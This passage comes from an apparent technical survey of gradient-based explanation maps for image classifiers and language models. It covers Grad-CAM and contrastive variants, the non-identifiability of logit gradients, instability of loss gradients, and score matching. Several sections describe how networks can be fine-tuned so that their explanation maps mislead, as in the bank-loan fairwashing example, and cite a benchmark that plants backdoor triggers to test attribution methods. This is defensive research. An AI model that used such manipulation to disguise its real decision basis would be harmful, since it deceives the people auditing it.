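The rows for the second-ranked class are the most informative. With the logit map, keeping the regions supposedly in its favour raised its relative probability from 0.288 to 0.461, but keeping the regions supposedly against it also raised that probability, to 0.402. Damaging a picture tends to move the relative probability of two classes towards 0.5 anyway, and the logit map's choice of regions added little to this effect. With the weighted map, keeping the positive regions made the second-ranked class the more likely of the two, and keeping the negative regions lowered its relative probability.

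The replication also found several errors and omissions in the original paper:

- The limit on pixel changes in the first experiment was 0.003, as Wang and Wang confirmed when asked, and not the 0.001 that they had reported.
- The printed update formula has the minimum and maximum swapped in the limits on pixel values. It also computes the direction from the original image at every step, when it should use the current one.
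- The paper doesn't mention that its VGG-16 used batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network. Eriksson and colleagues discovered this in a code repository.
- The photograph in the opening example, with the fulmar and the albatross, has the wrong label.

None of these errors overturns the numerical results. The pictures were harder to reproduce. Eriksson and colleagues found much larger negative areas in the Grad-CAM maps than Wang and Wang had shown, and suspected that the two groups had drawn them differently. The paper by Eriksson and colleagues also has an error in its formula for the mean contrast, which subtracts the sum of the other gradients without dividing by $C - 1$. With 1,000 classes, the weights in that formula add up to $-998$, so the gradient of a function common to all the logits would be multiplied by $-998$ instead of cancelling. This is probably a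 misprint, since they describe a tiny scaling factor in the mean contrast elsewhere.

The advantage almost disappeared for confident predictions. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images whose second-ranked class had a probability below 0.1. The first-ranked class began with an average probability of 0.985. Keeping its positive regions gave 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted one, while keeping its negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, respectively. They suggest that the many improbable rivals may largely cancel one another in the weighted sum, and that the target class dominates the comparison because a logit's gradient tends to be larger when the logit itself is. The positive-region result also had little room to improve because the classifier was already nearly certain.

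The method had mixed success on other architectures. For vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, most Grad-CAM maps made no sense with either target. A method that traces the transformer's attention back to the input worked better. For a picture of pad thai, it highlighted the noodles or the rice depending on the class, and the contrastive version was more detailed.

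Eriksson and colleagues also make a broader criticism, that every test scores a map by its effect on probabilities, so one would expect maps computed from probabilities to win. A less circular test uses pictures in which the researchers know beforehand which pixels matter. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add a trigger pattern to some training images and give those images a false label. The trained network then assigns any image with the trigger to the false class, so a good map for that class should highlight the trigger. One of their measures, the share of the trigger among the map's top pixels, involves neither logits nor probabilities. Another, the fractional change in a logit, compares one class's logit across versions of an image, so adding the same function to every logit would change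 it. In this benchmark, mentioned earlier, the better target depended on the type of method.

### Contrastive class activation maps

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, apply the comparison to HiResCAM, the position-by-position variant of Grad-CAM. If the last layer is linear and has no bias terms, the values in the HiResCAM map $H_i$ for class $i$ add up to that class's logit:

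$$f_i = \sum_{p,q} H_i(p,q).$$

Their shift theorem concerns adding the same matrix $M$ to every class's map. This changes each map's sum by the same number, the total of the entries of $M$, so the softmax gives the same probabilities. The total can be distributed over the entries of $M$ in any way. If $M$ is nonzero but its entries sum to zero, the maps change while every logit stays the same.

Setpal and Liu therefore subtract the maps of two classes, and call the result a *ContrastiveCAM*:

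$$D_{ij} = H_i - H_j.$$

The matrix $M$ cancels, which is what they mean by the uniqueness of these maps. The maps also contain enough information to recover the probability:

$$p_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp\Big(-\sum_{p,q} D_{ij}(p,q)\Big)\Big)^{-1}.$$

For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, the cat map minus the dog map sums to 1, and the cat map minus the car map sums to 2. With these two sums, the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1} + e^{-2})$, or 0.665, the probability of "cat" in the first table. The map for "cat" alone sums to 2, which is not enough to determine the probability.

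The proof of the shift theorem checks that the altered maps give the same probabilities, but not that a network could produce them. Suppose that we change only the last layer, by adding the same vector $c$ to every class's weights. If that layer averages each channel $A^k$ over $Z$ positions, every map changes by

$$M = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k c_k A^k.$$

The change to the map is a combination of the activation grids, so the map can't change at a position where every activation is zero. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels on a grid of 49 positions. For one picture, the channels may well be varied enough to produce any matrix. But the same $c$ applies to all pictures, and its 2,048 entries can't produce arbitrarily chosen changes at all 49 positions in more than 41 pictures. Changes to earlier layers could alter the maps in more ways.

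Uniqueness holds for two sets of maps that differ by a common matrix, but not for every pair of networks with the same probabilities. For example, a network could shift every activation grid one position to the right just before the averaging, with the last column wrapping round to the first. The averages, logits and probabilities would stay the same, but the ContrastiveCAMs computed from the shifted grids would shift by one position too. The probabilities fix the total of each contrastive map, and subtraction removes the common function, but the location of the evidence still depends on how the network is built.

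Setpal and Liu add that a position where all the contrastive maps are zero does not influence the prediction. Their proof shows that the activations at that position contribute nothing to the differences between logits. The pixels underneath may still influence the prediction, because in a convolutional network they also affect activations at neighbouring positions.

They use these maps in training to make classifiers rely less on the background. The ordinary cross-entropy loss can be written in terms of the contrastive maps of the correct class, and background evidence for that class lowers the loss. In their version, background evidence for any class raises the loss. On a data set of land birds and water birds, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 73.3% on test images with the usual backgrounds swapped, but fell from 98.7% to 94.4% on images with the usual backgrounds. On ImageNet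 pictures with replaced backgrounds, accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

The bird result is good evidence for the training method but not for subtracting maps. The bird task has two classes and a single output, so HiResCAM already explains one class against the other, as Setpal and Liu note, and there is no common function to remove. The smaller ImageNet gain could come from the subtraction, the new loss or both.

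Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, modify Grad-CAM instead. They replace the logit by its difference from a summary of the other logits and offer three summaries: the mean, the maximum and

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\exp f_j\Big).$$

Subtracting this last summary from $f_i$ gives the log-odds of class $i$ plus the constant $\log(C - 1)$, which does not affect the gradient. The log-sum-exp version of DiffGradCAM is therefore Grad-CAM applied to the log-odds. It is also the same as Wang and Wang's weighted Grad-CAM, except for the final ReLU.

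Because the softmax outputs add up to one, the gradients of the probabilities add up to zero, but the gradients of the logits need not. In the table for the three-class example, the derivatives of the probabilities are 0.30, $-0.19$ and $-0.11$, which add up to zero, while those of the logits are 2, 0 and $-1$, which add up to 1. Piland and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude from the softmax sum that the gradient of the true class's logit is minus the sum of the other logits' gradients. Inflating a single logit also changes the gaps between logits, contrary to what they write, and it changes the probabilities too. Only an equal increase in all the logits leaves the gaps unchanged.

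To test their maps, they fine-tuned four ImageNet classifiers for one epoch to produce Grad-CAM maps that highlight the edges of the picture. They then rescaled all maps to run from 0 to 1 and measured the mean squared difference between each network's maps before and after fine-tuning.

| Map | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
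| Contrast with the mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Contrast with the strongest rival | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| Log-odds | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |

The entries below the first row are not all zero, as they would be if the fine-tuning had only added a common function to the logits and left the activations unchanged. On ResNet and Inception, though, all three contrasts changed much less than Grad-CAM did, which fits with a large part of the manipulation being common to all classes.

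Piland and colleagues recommend the mean contrast, partly because it almost reproduces Grad-CAM in unmanipulated networks. This resemblance makes it a convenient replacement but is not evidence of accuracy, because the logit that Grad-CAM explains is not identifiable. The mean contrast's greater stability is a better reason to use it. However, like centring, it weights improbable classes as heavily as likely alternatives.

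### Two candidate words

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular question about the model. After "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher who studies grammar wants to know why the model prefers "are" to "is". Researchers therefore often explain the difference between two logits, here

$$f_{are} - f_{is} = \log\frac{p_{are}}{p_{is}}.$$

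The difference between the logits of "are" and "is" compares one class with one chosen rival, so any function added to every logit cancels. The difference can also be split among the model's components, because the hidden state that reaches the last layer is a sum of vectors from them. If we treat the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling, a component that adds the vector $m$ contributes $w_{are} \cdot m$ to the logit of "are" and $(w_{are} - w_{is}) \cdot m$ to the difference. Adding a vector $c$ to every token's weights changes the first contribution by $c \cdot m$ and leaves the second unchanged.

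In 2026, Kadav and colleagues applied shifts of this kind to real language models before rounding the weights. An attribution of a single logit could differ between the original and shifted models, but an attribution of the difference between two logits would not. In Gemma 4, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities only if it is taken after the tanh.

Logit differences are also useful in *activation patching*, which tests a component by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose we run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", then repeat the second run with one activation copied from the first. The logits might be as follows.

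| Run | "are" | "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| "The key to the cabinet" | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| "The key to the cabinet", patched | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The patch raised the logit of "are" by 3, although the two sentences differ by only 2 in that logit, so by this measure it restored 150% of the original effect. But it also raised the logit of "is". The difference between the two logits rose from $-1$ to 1, and full restoration would have brought it to 3, so by this second measure the patch restored half of the effect.

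Adding the same function to every logit would also leave the probability of "are" unchanged, but that probability depends on the logits of all the other tokens. An activation that makes the model treat the subject as plural may raise the logits of "were" and "have" along with that of "are". The probability of "are" could then barely change, even though the model has switched from singular to plural. The difference between the logits of "are" and "is" reflects the switch. But it can also rise when both words have become very unlikely, so it helps to check their probabilities too.

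## Why loss-gradients can diverge when losses barely differ

Two classifiers with the same probabilities at every input have the same loss-gradients, however much their logit-gradients differ. But if the probabilities differ even slightly, the loss-gradients can differ greatly, because a function can stay within a narrow band and still be steep, like a corrugated road that is never more than a centimetre from level. Gradients of contrasts and of the log-odds have the same problem.

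### A ripple on the loss

In the appendix of their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret add a low, fast sine wave to the loss of a class:

$$\tilde\ell_i(x) = \ell_i(x) + \varepsilon \sin(mx).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the height of the wave and $m$ sets how fast it oscillates. They state that the loss changes by at most $\varepsilon$ and that the absolute changes in the $D$ entries of the gradient sum to at most $m\varepsilon D$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the second bound grows without limit as $m$ grows, and they conclude that the gradients can diverge.

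An upper bound can't establish this by itself, because a gradient that hasn't changed at all also satisfies it. The formula is also ambiguous, since $x$ is a list of $D$ numbers and the loss is a single number. If we take the sine of each entry and add up the results, the loss can change by almost $\varepsilon D$, which breaks the first bound. Taking the sine of the sum of the entries, $s = x_1 + \dots + x_D$, makes both bounds correct. Every partial derivative of $\varepsilon\sin(ms)$ is $m\varepsilon\cos(ms)$, so the absolute changes add up to

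$$m\varepsilon D\,|\cos(ms)|.$$

This reaches $m\varepsilon D$ wherever $ms$ is a multiple of $\pi$, and averages 64% of that over a full wave. The gradients therefore diverge as $m$ grows.

However, no classifier has these losses, because the probabilities $p_i = \exp(-\ell_i)$ must add up to one. Adding $\varepsilon\sin(ms)$ to every class's loss multiplies every probability by $\exp(-\varepsilon\sin(ms))$, so they would add up to that factor instead. Adding the wave to only one class's loss changes that class's probability but not the others, so the sum would again differ from one. The wave could also make a very small loss negative, which would require a probability above one.

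### Moving the ripple into a logit

We can avoid these problems by changing a logit, because the softmax always produces valid probabilities. Let

$$\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) - \varepsilon\sin(ms)$$

for one class $i$, and leave the other logits alone. The minus sign makes the loss for class $i$ rise when the sine is positive. A small change in $f_i$ changes $\ell_i$ by $-(1 - p_i)$ times as much, and every other class's loss by $p_i$ times as much. Both factors are smaller than one in size, so no class's loss changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The new loss-gradient is

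$$\nabla_x \tilde\ell_i = \Big(\sum_{j} \tilde p_j \nabla_x f_j - \nabla_x f_i\Big) + (1 - \tilde p_i)\, m\varepsilon\cos(ms)\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of $D$ ones. The bracket is almost the original loss-gradient, since the new probabilities $\tilde p_j$ are almost the old ones. The absolute entries of the last term add up to $(1 - \tilde p_i)\,m\varepsilon D\,|\cos(ms)|$, which again grows without limit as $m$ grows.

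For the cat, dog and car classifier at $(1, 1)$, $s$ is 2 and the probability of "cat" is 0.665. The table shows the loss-gradient for "cat" with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and several values of $m$. The sine is zero at this input for each of these values, so the losses there don't change.

| $m$ | Loss-gradient for "cat" at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| no ripple | (−0.290, −0.135) |
| $\pi$ | (−0.289, −0.134) |
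| $100\pi$ | (−0.185, −0.030) |
| $1{,}000\pi$ | (0.762, 0.917) |
| $10{,}000\pi$ | (10.2, 10.4) |

With $m = 1{,}000\pi$, both signs flip, so pointed ears and fur now look like evidence against "cat", and fur looks more important than ears. The gradient is correct, but only over a tiny distance, because the sine stops rising once the ear score has increased by 0.0005. Raising the ear score by 0.1 still increases the probability of "cat" to 0.684, as it did without the ripple.

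A ripple can even change the loss-gradients without changing the probabilities on any ordinary image file. If all pixel values are multiples of 1/255, so is their sum $s$, and with $m = 2\pi \times 255$, or about 1,602, the sine is zero for every such image. Yet with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, every entry of the two classifiers' loss-gradients differs by $1.6\,(1 - p_i)$. Replacing $s$ with a weighted sum $v \cdot x$ makes the added gradient proportional to $v$, so a ripple can add any chosen picture to the gradient.

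The problem also occurs in trained networks. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) produced pairs of text classifiers that made the same prediction for 98–99% of inputs but had very different gradients.

### What smoothness rules out

An obvious reply is that a network trained on photographs is unlikely to contain such a fast ripple. To make this precise, suppose that the second derivative of each classifier's loss along any straight line has size at most $L$, and that the two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $h(t)$ be the difference between the losses at position $t$ on a line. Its second derivative is at most $2L$, so Taylor's theorem, applied to a step of length $a$ in each direction, gives

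$$h(t + a) - h(t - a) = 2a\,h'(t) + R, \qquad |R| \le 2La^2.$$

The left-hand side is at most $2\varepsilon$ in size, and therefore $|h'(t)| \le \varepsilon/a + La$. The best choice of step, $a = \sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$, gives

$$|h'(t)| \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon L}.$$

This is a form of Landau's inequality, which bounds a function's slope in terms of its size and second derivative. Since the line can have any direction, the bound also applies to the length of the difference between the two loss-gradients. The proof uses the two assumptions only within a distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon/L}$ of the image.

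For a fixed $L$, the loss-gradients must therefore converge as the losses do, but making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller makes the bound only ten times smaller. A ripple raises the bound by increasing $L$. In the toy classifier, the second derivatives of the original loss are below 1 everywhere, but the ripple with $m = 1{,}000\pi$ raises them to about 6,600.

Assuming smoothness does not help determine logit-gradients. Adding $5x_2 - 2x_1$ to every logit changed the gradient of one logit from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$, and a bound on second derivatives would not rule this function out, because its second derivatives are zero.

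### How sharply trained networks bend

Strictly, ReLU networks have no finite $L$, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin, which can make the network's gradient jump too. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, note that the second derivatives of the logits in such a network are exactly zero, but only very locally. This doesn't limit how much the gradient can change between nearby points, because a steep zigzag also has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its corners.

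They instead measured how much the loss-gradient of a ResNet-18 changes over a short distance. Each small photograph had 3,072 curvature values, one for each input dimension, and only a few were large, so the gradient is fairly stable in most directions. But the loss-gradient tends to point towards the direction of greatest curvature. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

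*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, by Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues including Fleuret (2022), measured second derivatives directly by replacing the ReLU with a very similar smooth function. It explained the loss rather than the logit because of the earlier result on logits. The table gives the paper's averages for a ResNet-18 on test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last two columns use the average curvature as $L$ in the bound $2\sqrt{\varepsilon L}$.

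| Training | Accuracy | Length of loss-gradient | Curvature | Bound on gradient gap for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon$ at which the bound equals the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 19.66 | 6,062 | 4.9 | 0.016 |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 7.99 | 501 | 1.4 | 0.032 |
| Low curvature and small gradients | 77.3% | 9.87 | 154 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

For the standard network, the bound allows a completely different gradient once the losses differ by 0.016, which corresponds to a probability of 0.689 instead of 0.700. For the low-curvature network, the difference must be ten times as large. That network is almost as accurate, but each pass through the training data took about 350 seconds instead of 100. These loss differences are only indicative, because $L$ must be the maximum curvature near the image and hold for both classifiers, whereas the measured curvatures are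 averages over test images.

The choice of activation function affects the curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that in a two-layer network, the second derivatives with respect to the input depend directly on those of the activation function. In adversarially trained ResNet-18 models, more sharply curved activations also led to a larger maximum curvature. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in the smoothness of their activation function (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*). On all three of their data sets, the gradient maps became grainier as the function approached a ReLU.

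A guaranteed $L$ is harder to obtain than an average. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes one for the logits of networks with smooth activations by combining bounds on each layer's slope and curvature. A bound for the loss follows because the softmax adds only limited curvature. The networks were small, with at most 4 million weights, and classified handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Training a convolutional network to keep the bound low reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 61%, although a different network stayed at about 62%.

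Networks trained separately for the same task often differ by much more than the values of $\varepsilon$ in the table. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) compared networks that differed only in their random starting values or in a single training example. On a credit-risk data set, models with similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five most important features. These models also differed in some predictions, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in what they learned.

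Black and colleagues also prove that two binary classifiers can give the same labels and still have arbitrarily different gradients everywhere except near the decision boundary. The label depends only on whether the score is positive, so they can take an unrelated function and add a constant in each region to give it the right sign without changing its slope. The gradients of two classifiers with nearly identical probabilities are much more constrained, since any large difference in slope must reverse within a short distance.

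### Averaging over noise

For the loss, SmoothGrad gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on $L$. Suppose that two losses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere and that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With many noisy copies, the difference between the two averaged gradients has a length of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

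With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the limit is 0.008, however fast the ripple oscillates. The SmoothGrad map of a logit has no such limit, because the function added to the logits can be large.

However, the map depends on the amount of noise, $\sigma$. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the log-probability as a sum of waves. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so a small but fast ripple can dominate a gradient. Averaging over noise shrinks fast waves the most. Together, the two operations emphasise a middle band of frequencies whose position depends on $\sigma$. For the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging, Mehrpanah et al. prove that maps made with different amounts of noise can contradict each other. They propose choosing the noise level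 by a fixed criterion, or combining maps from several levels, instead of picking the level whose map looks right.

### Confident predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret raise another concern, which applies even without fast ripples. The loss-gradient has a factor of $1 - p_i$, so it shrinks as the classifier becomes certain of class $i$. They argue that noise, such as from the randomness of training, can then easily dominate it.

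Whether this happens depends on where the noise enters. Noise in the weights affects the loss through the logits, so the factor $1 - p_i$ shrinks its contribution too, as it did for the ripple in a logit. Most heat maps are rescaled, so the ratio of noise to signal is what matters, and a higher $p_i$ does not by itself make that ratio worse. By contrast, nothing shrinks noise that enters after the softmax.

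*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes how, in practice, rounding can defeat attacks that search for small image changes that fool a classifier. These attacks follow the sign of the loss-gradient, which in principle doesn't depend on the gradient's size. But if rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, its sign gives no direction to follow. The paper proposes replacing the loss with a ratio of differences between logits, which doesn't change when the logits are shifted or rescaled together.

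Two classifiers can both have very low loss while relying on different features. For example, consider two-class classifiers with log-odds $10x_1$ and $10x_2$. At $(1, 1)$, both give their first class a probability of 0.99995. Their loss-gradients, $(-0.00045, 0)$ and $(0, -0.00045)$, are very close in absolute terms, but after rescaling, one map highlights only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$. The maps reflect a real difference between the classifiers, because at $(0, 1)$ the first classifier's probability drops to 0.5 while the second's does not change. Comparing their losses on confidently classified examples would not reveal this difference.

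The factor $1 - p_i$ may also explain why Srinivas and colleagues found loss-gradients and curvatures more than ten times larger on test images than on training images. It multiplies both the gradient and the second derivatives of the loss, and it is usually smaller on training images because networks are more confident on them. The factor cancels when the curvature is divided by the gradient's length, and this ratio was almost the same for the two sets of images.

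The factor also matters when researchers sum gradients from several predictions, as SmoothGrad does over noisy copies of an input. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) discusses methods that trace a language model's output to its training data using gradients with respect to the model's parameters. When loss gradients are summed over a document, confidently predicted tokens contribute almost nothing, and using the log-odds instead can preserve the information they carry.

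### Directions that the data never take

The bounds above require the two losses to be close throughout a neighbourhood of the image, but a test set compares them only at the test images. Many researchers believe that real images lie near a curved surface in the space of possible pixel values, so most small changes to an image lead off this surface. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows that training does not determine the gradient in directions that lead off it.

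In their simplest example, a bank decides on loans with a two-class model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank then adds the applicant's tax as a third feature, with a weight of zero. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision but changes the weights for gender, income and tax from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$. In the explanation, the decision now appears to depend on finances, although it still depends mainly on gender.

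The softmax does not cause this failure. The model's probability determines its single output, and the loss-gradient is equally misleading because it multiplies all three weights by the same factor. The two models differ for applicants whose tax is not 0.4 times their income, but the data contain none.

Anders and colleagues generalise the example to curved surfaces. If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$, a second classifier can agree with the first everywhere on the surface while its gradient closely matches almost any target map. With suitable scaling, the mean squared error between the gradient and the target is at most $d/D$. If photographs had 50 degrees of freedom among 150,528 input numbers, this bound would be about 0.0003.

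They also trained image classifiers to imitate the outputs of existing ones while producing explanation maps shaped like the number 42. The maps came close to the target on test images too, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. The maps explained pre-softmax scores, so part of the change could come from a function added to every logit that is near zero on the data but changes steeply in directions that lead away from it. Such a function would not change the loss-gradients. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from a change in the log-odds, but the mathematical argument applies to the log-odds as well as to a single logit.

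Anders and colleagues' remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the surface. For the loan model, this turns both the original and the manipulated weights into $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, which makes the role of gender visible again. For images, they have to estimate the surface, either from an image's nearest neighbours in the training set or with a second network trained to compress and reconstruct images. On CIFAR-10, the second approach took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Even when they trained a classifier to manipulate the projected maps, those maps were considerably more robust than ordinary ones.

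Projection doesn't remove a ripple that runs along the surface, or a common function that varies along it. It also changes what the map means. An ordinary gradient describes the effect of changing one feature while holding the others fixed, whereas the projected weights for income and tax describe the effect of changing both together, as happens with real applicants.

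## Logit-gradients as gradients of an implied data density

The loss does not constrain the part of the logit-gradients that all classes share. Yet the logit-gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object in a picture, as they did in the saliency maps of 2013. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also contain a rough model of what pictures of each class look like, and that the maps show this model rather than how the classifier tells the classes apart.

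### Reading the logits as a density

A probability density over pictures is a function with an integral of one that is larger for common kinds of picture than for rare ones. We can get one from any set of logits by treating their exponentials as an unnormalised joint density of the input and the class:

$$p(x, i) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{C} \int \exp f_j(x)\, dx.$$

Summing the joint density over the classes gives the density of the input alone, $p(x) = \exp S(x)/Z$, where $S$ is again the logarithm of the summed exponentials. Dividing the joint density by $p(x)$ gives the softmax formula for $p(i \mid x)$, so this reading is consistent with the classifier's probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret trace the idea to a 1990 paper by John Bridle.

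The density of pictures within class $i$ is $p(x \mid i) = p(x, i)/p(i)$. Neither $Z$ nor the overall class probability $p(i)$ depends on $x$, so both disappear when we differentiate the logarithm:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla_x f_i(x).$$

On this reading, the logit-gradient for "cat" is the direction in which changing the picture would most quickly make it more typical of cats. Srinivas and Fleuret assume that all classes are equally probable, but the identity does not require this.

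### The identifiable part and the free part

Since $f_i = \log p(i \mid x) + S$, the logit-gradient splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_x f_i(x) = \nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The gradient of $\log p(i \mid x)$ is the negative of the loss-gradient, so it is identifiable. The gradient of $\log p(x)$ is the same for every class. Adding the same function $g$ to every logit changes only this second gradient, turning $S$ into $S + g$ and multiplying the implied density by $e^{g(x)}$, up to a constant factor.

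We can therefore give a classifier any strictly positive implied density $q(x)$ by adding $g = \log q - S$ to every logit. The new logits are $\log p(i \mid x) + \log q(x)$, and the class probabilities are unchanged. If we use the log-probabilities as logits, the implied density is uniform.

For the cat, dog and car classifier at $(1, 1)$, the parts of the cat logit's gradient are as follows.

| | Pointed ears | Fur |
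|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $\log p(\text{cat} \mid x)$ | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Gradient of $\log p(x)$ | 0.210 | 1.365 |
| Logit-gradient for "cat" | 0.500 | 1.500 |

Nine tenths of the logit-gradient's value for fur comes from the implied density, under which furrier pictures are more common. Subtracting $1.5x_2$ from every logit changes the middle row to $(0.210, -0.135)$. Furrier pictures are now rarer under the implied density, but the top row stays the same.

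Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use this freedom deliberately in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They note that shifting the logits changes $\log p(x)$, and call the shift an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) makes the same point in terms of energies (negative log densities up to a constant), noting that an energy term that depends only on the input leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

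The density reading requires $\exp f_i$ to have a finite integral. The integral is always finite if the logits are continuous and every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, but it may be infinite over an unbounded input space. In the toy classifier, the car logit is zero everywhere, so its exponential is 1 everywhere and the integral is infinite unless we limit the range of the two features. We can still compute the gradient of such a logit, but it isn't the gradient of any log density.

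Comparing the implied density with real photographs also requires the photographs to have a density. If they lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface in pixel space, they have no density there, though adding a little noise to each photograph would give them one.

Nothing described so far makes the implied density resemble the real density of the data. To train for that resemblance directly, Grathwohl and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy loss while also raising $\log p(x)$ on real pictures and lowering it on pictures sampled from the network's own density. Their network could generate recognisable pictures, and it classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Much of the difference came from removing batch normalisation. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that ordinary training produces some of this resemblance unintentionally.

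*Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) uses the density reading to compute the gradient of $\log p(x)$ from the logits of an ordinary speech classifier. It uses this gradient only as an input to a second network, which learns the density gradient from data.

### Score matching

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret needed networks whose implied densities fitted the data better or worse. They used *score matching*, a method from 2005 that fits the gradient of a log density and so avoids computing $Z$. Applied to the logit of a picture's correct class, it minimises

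$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x \mid i) \big\rVert^2,$$

where the average is over real pictures of class $i$. The data's density gradient is unknown, but we can remove it. Expanding the square gives a term that involves only the data, which training can't affect, and a product of the two gradients. Because $p_{\text{data}} \nabla \log p_{\text{data}} = \nabla p_{\text{data}}$, integration by parts turns the product into second derivatives of the logit:

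$$-\int \nabla_x f_i \cdot \nabla_x p_{\text{data}}\, dx = \int p_{\text{data}}\, \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla_x^2 f_i\big)\, dx.$$

This step assumes that $p_{\text{data}} \nabla_x f_i$ falls to zero at the edge of the input space. The objective is then

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla_x^2 f_i\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla_x f_i \rVert^2\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each feature. Lowering it makes the logit curve downwards around real pictures, and lowering the other term brings the logit's slope there closer to zero. Real pictures therefore end up near local maxima of the logit, as they should if the logit represents a density that is highest where the data are.

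A small CIFAR photograph has 3,072 features, so computing the trace exactly is slow. The usual shortcut estimates it from random directions, at a cost of two backward passes for each. Srinivas and Fleuret found a cheaper estimate:

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla_x^2 f_i\big) \approx h(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[f_i(x + v) - f_i(x)\big],$$

where $v$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. The slope of the logit has no effect on the average, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely, so only the curvature remains. For instance, $f = -x^2/2$ has a second derivative of $-1$. Noise lowers it by $\sigma^2/2$ on average, and multiplying by $2/\sigma^2$ gives $-1$.

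Each noise sample needs only one extra forward pass, but the estimate is noisier because the slope's contribution doesn't cancel exactly with a finite number of samples. For a quadratic logit, this adds at most $4\lVert \nabla_x f_i \rVert^2/\sigma^2$ to the variance. A larger $\sigma$ reduces this added variance but makes the approximation less accurate for logits that aren't quadratic.

Score matching also has a flaw with finite training data. A network can lower the objective without limit by placing an ever sharper peak on each training picture. Adding noise to the pictures, a common remedy, didn't help, so Srinivas and Fleuret added a penalty on the square of $h$. Their conference poster gives the full training loss as

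$$\ell_i(x) + \lambda\Big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla_x f_i(x) \rVert^2 + \mu\, h(x)^2\Big).$$

With their value of $\mu = 10^{-4}$, the sum $h + \mu h^2$ is lowest at $h = -5{,}000$, so sharpening a peak beyond that raises the sum. They also replaced the ReLU with a smooth function to get usable second derivatives.

### Four networks on CIFAR-100

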